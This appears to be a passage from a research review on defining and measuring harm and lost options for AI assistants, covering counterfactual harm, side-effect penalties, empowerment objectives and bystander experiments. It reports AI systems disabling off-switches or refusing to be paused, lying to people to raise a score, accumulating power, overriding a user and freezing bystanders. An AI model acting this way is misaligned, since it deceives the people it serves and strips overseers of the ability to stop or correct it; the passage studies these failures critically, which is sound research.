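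The last candidate baseline is what the person is due, as in London and Heidari's thresholds. Beckers and colleagues use a baseline of this kind to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, he doesn't seem to harm Robin. But he plausibly does if Robin has been his caddy for years and has received new clubs every season. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

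In these examples, custom determines what people are entitled to, and AI systems can change customs. If every home-care assistant locked the door at six, old people might stop expecting to go out in the evening, and being locked in would no longer count as a loss. Defining the entitlement as a fixed level of well-being avoids this problem but misses losses above that level. For example, someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

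### The counterfactual account

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the *counterfactual comparative account*: an event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They replace "without it" with a default action, which whoever applies the formula has to choose. It may be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. The harm done by an action is then:

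Harm = the average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The average is over the outcomes the same person might have had under the default action, given what did happen. The maximum prevents some people's gains from offsetting other people's losses.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With no treatment as the default, the results are:

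| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues report that doctors prefer treatment 1. But a system that maximises expected survival ranks the two equally, because treatment 2's extra benefit exactly cancels its extra harm. Richens and colleagues therefore multiply the expected harm by a weight for aversion to causing harm, and subtract the result from the expected utility.

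The change can reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the benefit by 2% and the expected harm by 90%. They also proved that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. For instance, penalising deaths under treatment 2 more heavily works only until the facts about the treatments change.

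### When something else would have caused the same loss

Suppose the assistant locks the door at six, and a separate security system would otherwise have locked it a minute later. On the counterfactual account, the assistant has done the man almost no harm. Philosophers call such cases *preemption*, and Beckers and colleagues consider them a fatal problem for simple counterfactual definitions. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him, yet the heart attack surely harmed him. They also imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it.

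On their causal account, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up with less than a *default utility*, which represents what would be normal or due.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses Halpern's definition of causation, which allows us to hold some facts fixed when we imagine the alternative. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, the security system did not lock the door, because the door was already locked. If we hold that fixed and remove the assistant's action, the door is open, so the assistant's action caused it to be locked.

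*Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures harm by how far a person's outcome falls below the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. If the default tip is 20% and a waiter gets nothing, the harm is 20%, even if the diner had considered leaving 50%.

Richens and colleagues deal with preemption differently, by counting only effects along chosen causal paths. In the door example, they could ignore the effect of the assistant's action on the security system. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths lets the modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which the causal account finds too much harm. An officer leaves a soldier to drown, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The officer could not have saved him, but if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter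 did not fire, the officer's inaction caused the death and so counts as harm.

The causal account also leaves the modeller free to choose which alternatives to consider, as one of its own examples shows. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, and Bob is slightly injured. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", because the alternative was worse. Bob says that he would have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add an alert to the list of alternatives, the harm is strict. The list therefore works much like a baseline, and the manufacturer has an interest in keeping it short.

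### Is counterfactual harm coherent?

Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of either treatment in Richens and colleagues' example would show that 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated ones survive. Those rates are consistent with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) stress in *Counterfactual Harm* that even a perfect trial gives only such bounds, and that narrowing them requires untestable assumptions.

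They also show that comparing treatments in pairs can produce a cycle. In their invented example, one sixth of untreated tuberculosis patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half the patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

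Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce a circle. They show that the three treatments can then come out in any order, depending on the utilities chosen. Keeping the baseline fixed also avoids the circle, which appears only because the baseline moves from no treatment to the strong drug, much as the daily errands did damage by moving the baseline a little each day.

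A second dispute is whether harms should weigh more than benefits. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in *Russian roulette* (2024), consider a choice between a revolver that kills one player in six and one that kills one in seven. If the two risks are independent, switching to the safer gun saves 14% of players, who would have died with the other, and kills 12%, who would have lived. A rule that gives lives saved half the weight of lives lost therefore recommends the deadlier gun.

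Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, answer by applying the same numbers to a judge's choice between releasing people before trial and imposing cash bail. Bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of them and causes the rearrest of 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did. This seems a convincing defence of the formula's consistency, but the weight is still a moral choice that suits only some situations.

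The definition is also hard to use for checking what an AI system counts as harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observers cannot infer from a system's behaviour alone how much harm it expects its actions to cause.

### Putting options in place of utility

These definitions normally measure how well a person's life goes. If the man was going to read anyway, the locked door leaves his utility unchanged, so it does him no harm under either definition. If we measure his options instead, the locked door counts as a loss under both definitions, whether or not he would have gone out.

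*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies a case between the two. A system gives an expert a shortlist of answers, such as diagnoses, from which they must choose. The paper counts the expert as harmed if they would have been right alone but are wrong with the system. Assuming that shortening a list never misleads anyone if the right answer stays on it, harm occurs exactly when the system removes the right answer and the expert would have picked it. Removing a wrong answer does no harm. That is sensible for diagnoses, but the man's choice of how to spend his evening has no right answer.

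Measuring harm as lost freedom replaces the causal account's default utility with a default set of options. If the man is due four ways to spend his evening, an assistant that locks the door harms him, while one that could have arranged a fifth option and did not has only failed to benefit him.

Measuring harm by options also requires deciding when to average over chance. Goal-attainment power does so first, because it starts from the chance of reaching each goal. Both of the treatments above raise a patient's chance of surviving from 50% to 80%, so neither reduces the patient's power, even though treatment 2 kills 10% of patients. Gelman and Mikhaeil recommend averaging first to avoid the roulette result, but Koch and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this removes the extra weight on harm altogether. To distinguish the two treatments, we would have to consider separately the patients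 who would have survived untreated. Treatment 2 lowers their chance of surviving from 100% to 80%.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty for lost empowerment would miss when one reachable state replaces another, because the total number of options stays the same. A definition that compares options one by one and counts only the decreases would detect the exchange, but it would also count exchanges that the person welcomes.

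### The first penalties for lost options

Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* was one of the first measures to put lost options into an AI system's objective. Earlier methods checked only whether an agent could return to its starting state, so breaking one vase was as bad as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead asks how easily the agent could reach every possible state:

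Penalty = the average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state)

In a test of relative reachability, an agent had to move a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner was quicker but put many more states out of reach than pushing it sideways. The agent pushed the box into the corner under the older penalty, but took the longer route under relative reachability.

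*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which considers the goals an agent can achieve rather than the states it can reach. For each of several auxiliary goals, it measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve that goal, compared with doing nothing at that step. The agent's reward falls in proportion to the total change. Turner and colleagues chose the goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in simple grid worlds. They reasoned that breaking expensive equipment interferes with so many goals that it probably interferes with the right one too.

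Unlike relative reachability, this method penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty for losses alone does not discourage this. In tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while an agent using the full method, with a model to predict delayed effects, left it alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method, allows other scores in place of the auxiliary goals, and adjusts the weight of the penalty during use to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

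Both penalties measure the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted an agent that could still pursue the right goal after its designers corrected it. But the agent's options are a poor substitute for human freedom. The home-care assistant can unlock the front door at any time, so locking the door barely reduces its options, even though the man cannot get out. Giving him his own key would restore his freedom, but both penalties would count this against the assistant because it could no longer keep the door shut.

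Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, made this criticism and rewarded agents according to how well others could do afterwards. One version lowers the agent's reward if others' prospects fall below their initial level, but does not raise it if they improve. It needs a list of others' possible goals, with probabilities, and it measures how well they can expect to do, not how many options they have. Because its baseline is the initial state, the assistant would again be blamed for the man's knees.

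## How do AI systems behave when they aim to give people more options?

Some researchers have rewarded AI systems for adding to what a person can do, rather than penalising them for removing options. Their results matter for a definition of harm because how these systems behave can expose flaws in a measure that are easy to miss on paper.

### Blocks, doors and a moon lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), added a person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to an assistant's ordinary reward. In their first test, a simulated person on a grid tried to reach a goal but could not move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. Du and colleagues compared it with an assistant that guessed the goal from the person's movements. When the person started in the centre with a block on each side,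 100 trials gave these results:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps, if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses among all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants failed when they pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither made progress before time ran out. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem, but the person took almost twice as many steps as with an assistant whose short list of possible goals included the right one. People seem to take longer to reach their goal when an assistant ignores what they want, but they may not reach it at all if the assistant guesses wrong.

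For their second test, Du and colleagues had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. It earned a reward for successful landings but could not see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one that also earned a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. Empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the bonus used a rough substitute, which was how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten simulated random sequences of actions.

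The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. The copilot learned to steady the craft without being programmed to. Players also rated their control of the craft higher, at 4.7 out of 7 versus 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of survey questions.

When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing. A hovering craft has more options than a landed one because it can still go almost anywhere. Similarly, the older man has to give up most of his options for the evening to enjoy any of them, so an assistant that aimed only to preserve his options would have a reason to keep him standing in the hall with his coat on.

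Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching, without a simulator. They trained helpers to maximise another agent's choice, which they estimated in three ways: the number of states the agent can reach within a few steps, the uncertainty about which state it will be in, and the uncertainty about its next move. In one environment, the other agent must get through a door to reach an apple, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Across three environments, these helpers did about as well as helpers trained on the other agent's actual reward, and sometimes better. They also found cases in which maximising choice led to poor help.

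The estimates are easier to compute than empowerment but less suitable for measuring harm. Uncertainty about the next state rises with chance as well as choice. Uncertainty about the next move has the same weakness as effective empowerment, since it is zero for a man who always reads, even if he could do other things.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* made effective empowerment practical in larger environments. Its method trains a neural network to distinguish states that followed a person's action from states that did not. The easier it is to tell them apart, the more information the person's actions carry about the future. The assistant outperformed earlier methods on harder versions of Du and colleagues' block-moving task, and it also worked in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together.

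### Stopping where the programmer has to decide

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Such an assistant often suggests a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it and then has to find and fix the one part the assistant guessed wrong. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

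The assistant is trained on existing programs. The method cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) after the cut. It then keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold, 2^−η, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that stretch. The developer chooses η, the most surprise, in bits, that a suggestion may contain.

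Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.30. Their running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.83 and 0.25. If η is 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop. The fourth token might be where the programmer chooses between two ways of sorting a list.

As described earlier, a person's effective empowerment cannot exceed the uncertainty about what they will do next. The improbability of the text that actually followed gives a rough estimate of that uncertainty. When the uncertainty is low, the programmer would have had little influence by writing the text personally, and so loses little influence if the assistant writes it.

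Low uncertainty guarantees low influence, but a highly uncertain choice can also have little influence. For example, the name a programmer will give a variable is hard to predict but usually matters very little, and the assistant will still tend to stop for it as it would for an important decision.

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a second language model in the role of the programmer, on 554 problems from programming competitions. The table shows how often the pair solved a problem, next to the result for the best of the other assistants they tried:

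| Assistant | Simulated programmer | With Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did better in every comparison, by two to eleven percentage points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192%, but only the most favourable comparison in the results comes close to that. The stopping point seems to matter. With Llama 3.3 as the programmer, an assistant trained to stop after a random number of tokens helped solve only 11.2% of the problems, compared with 28.2% for the same model with Empower.

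However, the model that played the programmer had also written the programs in the assistant's training material, so the assistant had practised predicting the same model it later helped. It would not have this advantage with a programmer whose work it had not trained on.

In the study with real people, 18 participants each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

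| | Empower | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower therefore made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. They still accepted fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21. Most participants (61%) found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but with so few people in the study, this could easily be chance.

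The study cannot separate the effect of stopping at the right place from the effect of interrupting less, because Empower's suggestions were both rarer and about half as long. It also used a much looser threshold than the main simulations, η = 4, which participants in a pilot had tended to prefer. This setting lets a suggestion continue until its combined probability falls to one in sixteen. In the example above, the assistant would also write the fourth token, making the decision for the programmer.

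### Does better coding show protected freedom?

It does so only indirectly. Programmers could reject any suggestion from either assistant, so neither took any option away. Each problem also had a fixed goal, which was to pass the tests. Protecting a programmer's freedom would mean preserving their ability to write other programs they might have wanted, and nobody measured that.

The participants' preference is some evidence that people like an assistant to leave decisions to them. But it is weak evidence that the assistant protects their freedom, because Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to disempower the user received above-average approval.

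The question matters more if assistants act instead of suggesting. Ellis and colleagues expect their method to extend to agents that automatically take actions they recognise a person would predictably take. A programmer can ignore a suggestion, but if an assistant locks the door for a man who predictably stays in, he can't ignore the lock when he wants to go out.

### Menus, confirmations and promises

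Heitzig and Potham used small mathematical models to work out what a system would do if it tried to increase people's goal-attainment power. Their results are predictions about an idealised system, but they show which behaviour the measure rewards.

One prediction is that the system will limit the number of options it offers. In the earlier example, the man's power was highest with eight items on the menu, which follows from a general formula. If a person is w times as likely to pick the item they want as any other particular item, the best menu has about (w − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where ζ is the exponent in the measure. With an exponent of 2, a drop in w from nine to three, perhaps because the man is tired, cuts the best menu from eight items to two. A shorter menu suits a tired man, but the formula determines only its length. Since the measure treats all goals alike, the assistant has no reason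 to include the call to his daughter.

The system should also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose the man wants one of two things and says the wrong one in ten per cent of cases, both when he gives an order and when he confirms it. The assistant acts once he has given the same answer a set number of times, and starts again if he contradicts himself. Each answer takes time, which reduces the value of success by 1%. Heitzig and Potham's formula then gives him the following capability to get what he wants, next to the result from their 2025 version:

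| Times the assistant asks back | 2026 formula | 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

In the current version, the assistant checks with the user once. Under the earlier formula, it checked twice because the formula ignored the time taken by the first check. The difference between checking once and twice is only about half a percentage point in either version, so the exact number of checks means little. In general, a single check removes most of the risk of a mistaken order, and further checks mainly cause delay.

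Both calculations assume that the assistant's objective includes only the man's current power. If the objective also includes his future power, Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to ask more often, because he keeps both options until the assistant acts. This is a mild form of the problem with the hovering spacecraft.

A third prediction is that the system will make binding promises. Suppose the assistant has two buttons, one for the radio and one for a record, but has not labelled them. Whichever the man wants, he has a 50% chance of pressing the right button, so his power is −1 bit with an exponent of 2. If the assistant plays the radio without asking, his power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to playing whichever he selects, he can reliably get either, and his power is 1 bit. An assistant that maximised his empowerment would have no reason to add the labels, because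 his presses determine what plays whether or not he knows which button is which.

Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this result. If the person is fully rational and the system can commit itself to any plan, no strategy is better for the system than committing at the start to what it would have done anyway. The man might benefit more from a binding promise to open the door whenever he asks than from an assistant that always happens to open it, because he could arrange a card game in advance. They also conjecture that the system would follow most social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people rely on others to follow them.

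### Would it let people switch it off?

In another of Heitzig and Potham's models, the assistant has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. The buttons add to the person's power because the person might want to pause or destroy the assistant. But the person also has less power without the assistant's help, temporarily after a pause and permanently after its destruction. For most of the values Heitzig and Potham tried, the assistant disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

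However, the assistant does not always allow a pause. In one example, the person's power score is 100 with the assistant's help and 90 without it. Unless the destroy button is very unlikely to be used, the assistant leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press that button less than about one time in eleven. If the assistant's help were worth twice as much, this limit would be roughly half as high.

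This seems to undermine human oversight, because people may especially need to stop a system that overestimates its own usefulness, and the overestimate gives the system a reason to disable its off-switch. Turner and colleagues found that an agent might disable its off-switch to preserve its own abilities. Here the system would do so to preserve the person's abilities, but the person would be just as unable to stop it.

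Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might at any time break down, or even begin to minimise people's power. It would then have a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. The system occasionally refuses to be paused, but only when refusing raises people's measured power, so they leave open whether this behaviour is undesirable.

### The 2025 experiment

Heitzig and Potham also ran a small experiment, though it tested none of these predictions. A simulated person stood behind a locked door on a grid and wanted to reach a particular square. The robot did not know which square, and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned a model of how the person would behave with each goal, then learned which of its own actions would raise the person's power.

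In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Moving away is the most interesting step, because a robot trained only to open the door could have stayed in the doorway. But the experiment had only one simulated person, did not compare the method with any other, and gave the robot no way to gain points by doing something objectionable. It shows that a system can learn to help by maximising this measure, but not whether the system would avoid harm.

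### Helpful lies and spare switches

Some of the incentives that Heitzig and Potham derive are plainly unwelcome. One is an incentive to mislead people about each other. Suppose the man and his neighbour share an icy path, and each can either help to clear it or leave the work to the other. With the numbers from Heitzig and Potham's example, their chances of getting out that evening are:

| | Man's chance | Neighbour's chance |
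|---|---|---|
| Neither clears the path | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Only the man clears it | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the neighbour clears it | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both clear it | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Each person would rather leave the work to the other, but would rather do it alone than have nobody do it. If each knows what the other will do, only one of them works. If the assistant falsely tells each of them that the other will do nothing, both go out to clear the path, and each has a 75% chance. Lying therefore earns the assistant a higher score, because the average chance rises from 67% to 75% and the measure also scores more equal results higher.

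In the earlier example, the same measure counted the assistant's lie to the man that the café had closed as a loss. It considers only how a false belief affects what people can achieve, so it penalises some deception and rewards the rest. London and Heidari's account of deception covers both cases, because in each the assistant steers people's choices by controlling what they know. Heitzig and Potham say the better outcome might justify the manipulation. They also propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what the system itself predicts.

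Another unwelcome incentive is to act in ways that give the AI system power as a side effect. In one example, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot gives people the switches they can read and keeps the others, because handing over switches people can't use would delay opening the next box. People gain power with every box, but the robot gains more. If the robot has to flip its own switches to open the next box, it will use that power too.

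Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether an AI system gaining power is a problem as long as people gain power too. It probably is a problem for a harm specification, because people who can do more than before may still be losing control over what happens to them. The system would also have reasons to withhold dangerous objects and to shift power from one person to another.

### Why not maximise fully?

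Heitzig and Potham's system maximises their measure only softly, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. The system chooses actions at random but favours those with higher scores, and a parameter, β, sets how strongly. They set β to 5 in the 2025 experiment, which made an action 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as one that scored one bit lower. Lowering β makes the system take actions that are harmful by its own measure more often, while raising it leads to more actions that only appear good because the measure or the system's model of the world is wrong.

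This is a sensible precaution, but it does not correct the measure. If a lie scores one bit higher than the truth and these are the only two choices, a system with a β of 5 will lie 32 times out of 33. Randomness can also be dangerous. Heitzig and Potham consider a version of the boxes in which some switches would destroy the world, and point out that a soft maximiser always has some chance of flipping one. They suggest the system should plan as if it were prone to mistakes, then act more carefully than it had assumed.

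Soft maximisation also weakens some of the reassuring predictions. The results about binding promises and the pause button assume a system that always takes the best action. A soft maximiser would sometimes act differently, for instance by disabling the pause button.

Heitzig and Potham call for independent teams to look for failures in the whole approach, including the system's model of the world. They worry that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model. An assistant with such a model could record a gain in the man's power because it now predicts that he can manage the icy hill, even though he still cannot get to the café.

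## What if one person gains options and another loses them?

Most of the experiments described so far had one assistant and one person. When several people share a space, an assistant that gives its user more options may leave someone else with fewer. Yang and colleagues describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so that the rest of the team can no longer organise their own work. They call such people *bystanders*. The assistant affects them but does not serve them, and they never agreed to it.

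### A bystander on the grid

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated worlds, to see how often this happens. Each world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and get a new goal when they arrive. Neither can pass through a box. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and its reward does not depend on what happens to the bystander.

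After training, Yang and colleagues estimated the bystander's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and compared it with the estimate for the same layout when the assistant acted at random. If the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant, they counted the layout as a case of disempowerment.

They tested assistants with four levels of ability, on 100 random layouts each. One version of each assistant tried to raise the user's empowerment, and another tried to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment:

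| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the objectives is small enough to be due to chance in the top two rows, but not in the other two. Giving the assistant more ability did not always increase disempowerment, perhaps because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without blocking anyone.

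The assistants obstructed the bystander in different ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow passage and stood in it.

The most striking result is the 96%. The assistant that inferred goals repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated these movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander, because its estimate of the user's empowerment was already calculated with the bystander moving at random. This explanation is plausible but untested. The paper's appendix also describes the goal-based assistant as knowing the user's goal, so noise would have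 less to interfere with.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before they could enter a goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals overall, but the user reached fewer. The method also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder with more bystanders.

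### Is a random assistant a fair comparison?

Yang and colleagues compare their trained assistant with one that moves boxes at random, which they label "no assistance" even though it can change the bystander's options. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant leaves the box alone because the user's goal never appears in that corner. The random assistant sometimes moves it, so the trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander, although the bystander would also have stayed trapped with an assistant that did nothing. Yang and colleagues accept that leaving the box is an omission, but their measure does not separate omissions from interference.

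A random reference can also make an assistant look better than it is. If assistants can freeze people, a random one will presumably freeze the bystander sometimes, which lowers the standard for the trained assistant. This may partly explain why the most powerful assistant has the lowest figure in the table, 27%.

The published algorithm estimates a person's empowerment by assuming that everyone else moves at random during the three steps it looks ahead. The estimate therefore reflects how the assistant has already changed the grid, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. An assistant that waited beside an open door, ready to shut it whenever the bystander came near, would seem almost harmless while it waited.

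Finally, the program that generates the layouts surrounds the user with boxes at the start and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the user has a lot to gain and the bystander has a lot to lose. The percentages apply only to shared spaces laid out this way. The comparison between the two objectives is more reliable because both were tested with the same layouts and reference.

### Adding up power across people

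A plain sum of two people's empowerment allows any loss to the bystander if the user gains slightly more. Heitzig and Potham wanted a total that gives priority to whoever has least. They combine people's goal-attainment power as follows:

Total power = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people

The parameter ξ sets how much inequality counts against the total. When ξ = 2 and every option is certain to work, a person with n options adds 1/n² to the sum, and a smaller sum is better. Someone with one option (0 bits) adds 1, someone with two (1 bit) adds 1/4, and someone with four (2 bits) adds 1/16.

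Suppose four people have two options each. The sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1. If one of them drops to a single option, that person contributes 1 to the sum. The other three still contribute a positive amount, however many options they gain, so the sum exceeds 1 and the total falls. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in general, no gain to k others who have 1 bit each can offset one person's drop from 1 bit to 0, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. In their 2025 version they suggested ξ = 1, which protects a person's last bit against gains to only one other person.

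The formula follows from a list of axioms, many of them also used for the measure of individual power. A less familiar one is that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, which keeps the focus on people who lack power. Heitzig and Potham then need to assume either that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, or that some losses are too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. Either way, the axioms require only that ξ be above zero, and how far above is a moral choice.

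### How strong should the priority be?

Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. There is a good case for giving some priority to people with few options, because a second option gives a person a choice, while a hundredth usually adds little. London and Heidari's first condition is stricter, because under it no benefit to others can justify leaving someone without a decent life.

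The trouble is that the formula protects a person's last bit regardless of which options it represents. Suppose three housebound neighbours could each reach the whole town if the assistant opened a gate across a fourth neighbour's path. If this left the fourth neighbour with one option instead of two, the formula would forbid opening the gate, even if the lost option was trivial.

The protection nearly disappears as the number of other people grows. No gain to three others can outweigh the loss, but four others can outweigh it by going from two options to five each. A million others need to gain only about two millionths of a bit each. A ξ of 2 therefore gives very little protection to any one user of a company's assistant that has millions of users. Ensuring that no gain to a million others could outweigh one person's loss would take a ξ of about 20.

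The formula also measures how much power people have without tracking who has lost any. Suppose the older man's daughter has only two ways to spend her weekend because she worries about him on the ice. If the assistant locks his door in the evenings, he goes from four options to three, which adds about 0.05 to the sum. She goes from two to three, which subtracts about 0.14. The sum falls, which counts as an improvement, so the assistant has a reason to lock him in. Her gain might justify his loss, but a harm specification should still count it. The formula for counterfactual harm does, because it counts each person's losses separately.

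Giving priority to the weakest also makes the list of goals more important, because a person gets less priority when the assistant divides their options more finely. If it counts each of the man's fifty books as a goal, he has 53 options and adds less than 1/2,800 to the sum. Locking his door then barely changes the total, and a tiny gain to his daughter outweighs it.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the total only as a constraint on an assistant that otherwise works for its own user. This would give bystanders some weight, but the assistant could still take options from one person to give them to another.

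### The room that anyone can leave

All these totals start from what individuals can do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen devised a case to show that a group can be unfree even if each of its members is free. Ten people are in a locked room, and each can reach a key to the door, but the door will let only one person out before it closes for good. Nobody leaves, so each of the ten keeps the option of leaving, just as they would if the door let everybody out in turn. Adding up their options therefore gives the same total for both rooms. Cohen concluded that the ten are collectively unfree. He made the same point about workers under capitalism. Any one of them might rise into a higher class, but they could not all do so.

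Goal-attainment power differs between the two rooms because it averages over what other people might want. Suppose each person is as likely to want to leave as to stay, and everyone who wants to leave has an equal chance of reaching the door first. Someone who wants to leave then succeeds about one time in five. If staying and leaving are the only goals, each person's power is about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit in the room that everyone can leave. The difference would disappear if the system instead used its predictions of people's actual goals and correctly predicted that nobody would try to leave.

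Andreas Schmidt, in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, explains the case without attributing freedom to groups. He argues that the prisoners are unfree because they dominate one another, since any of them could shut the other nine in forever. This follows Philip Pettit's republican theory, which holds that people are less free if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Similarly, an assistant with sole control of the man's front door has power over him even on the evenings when it leaves the door open.

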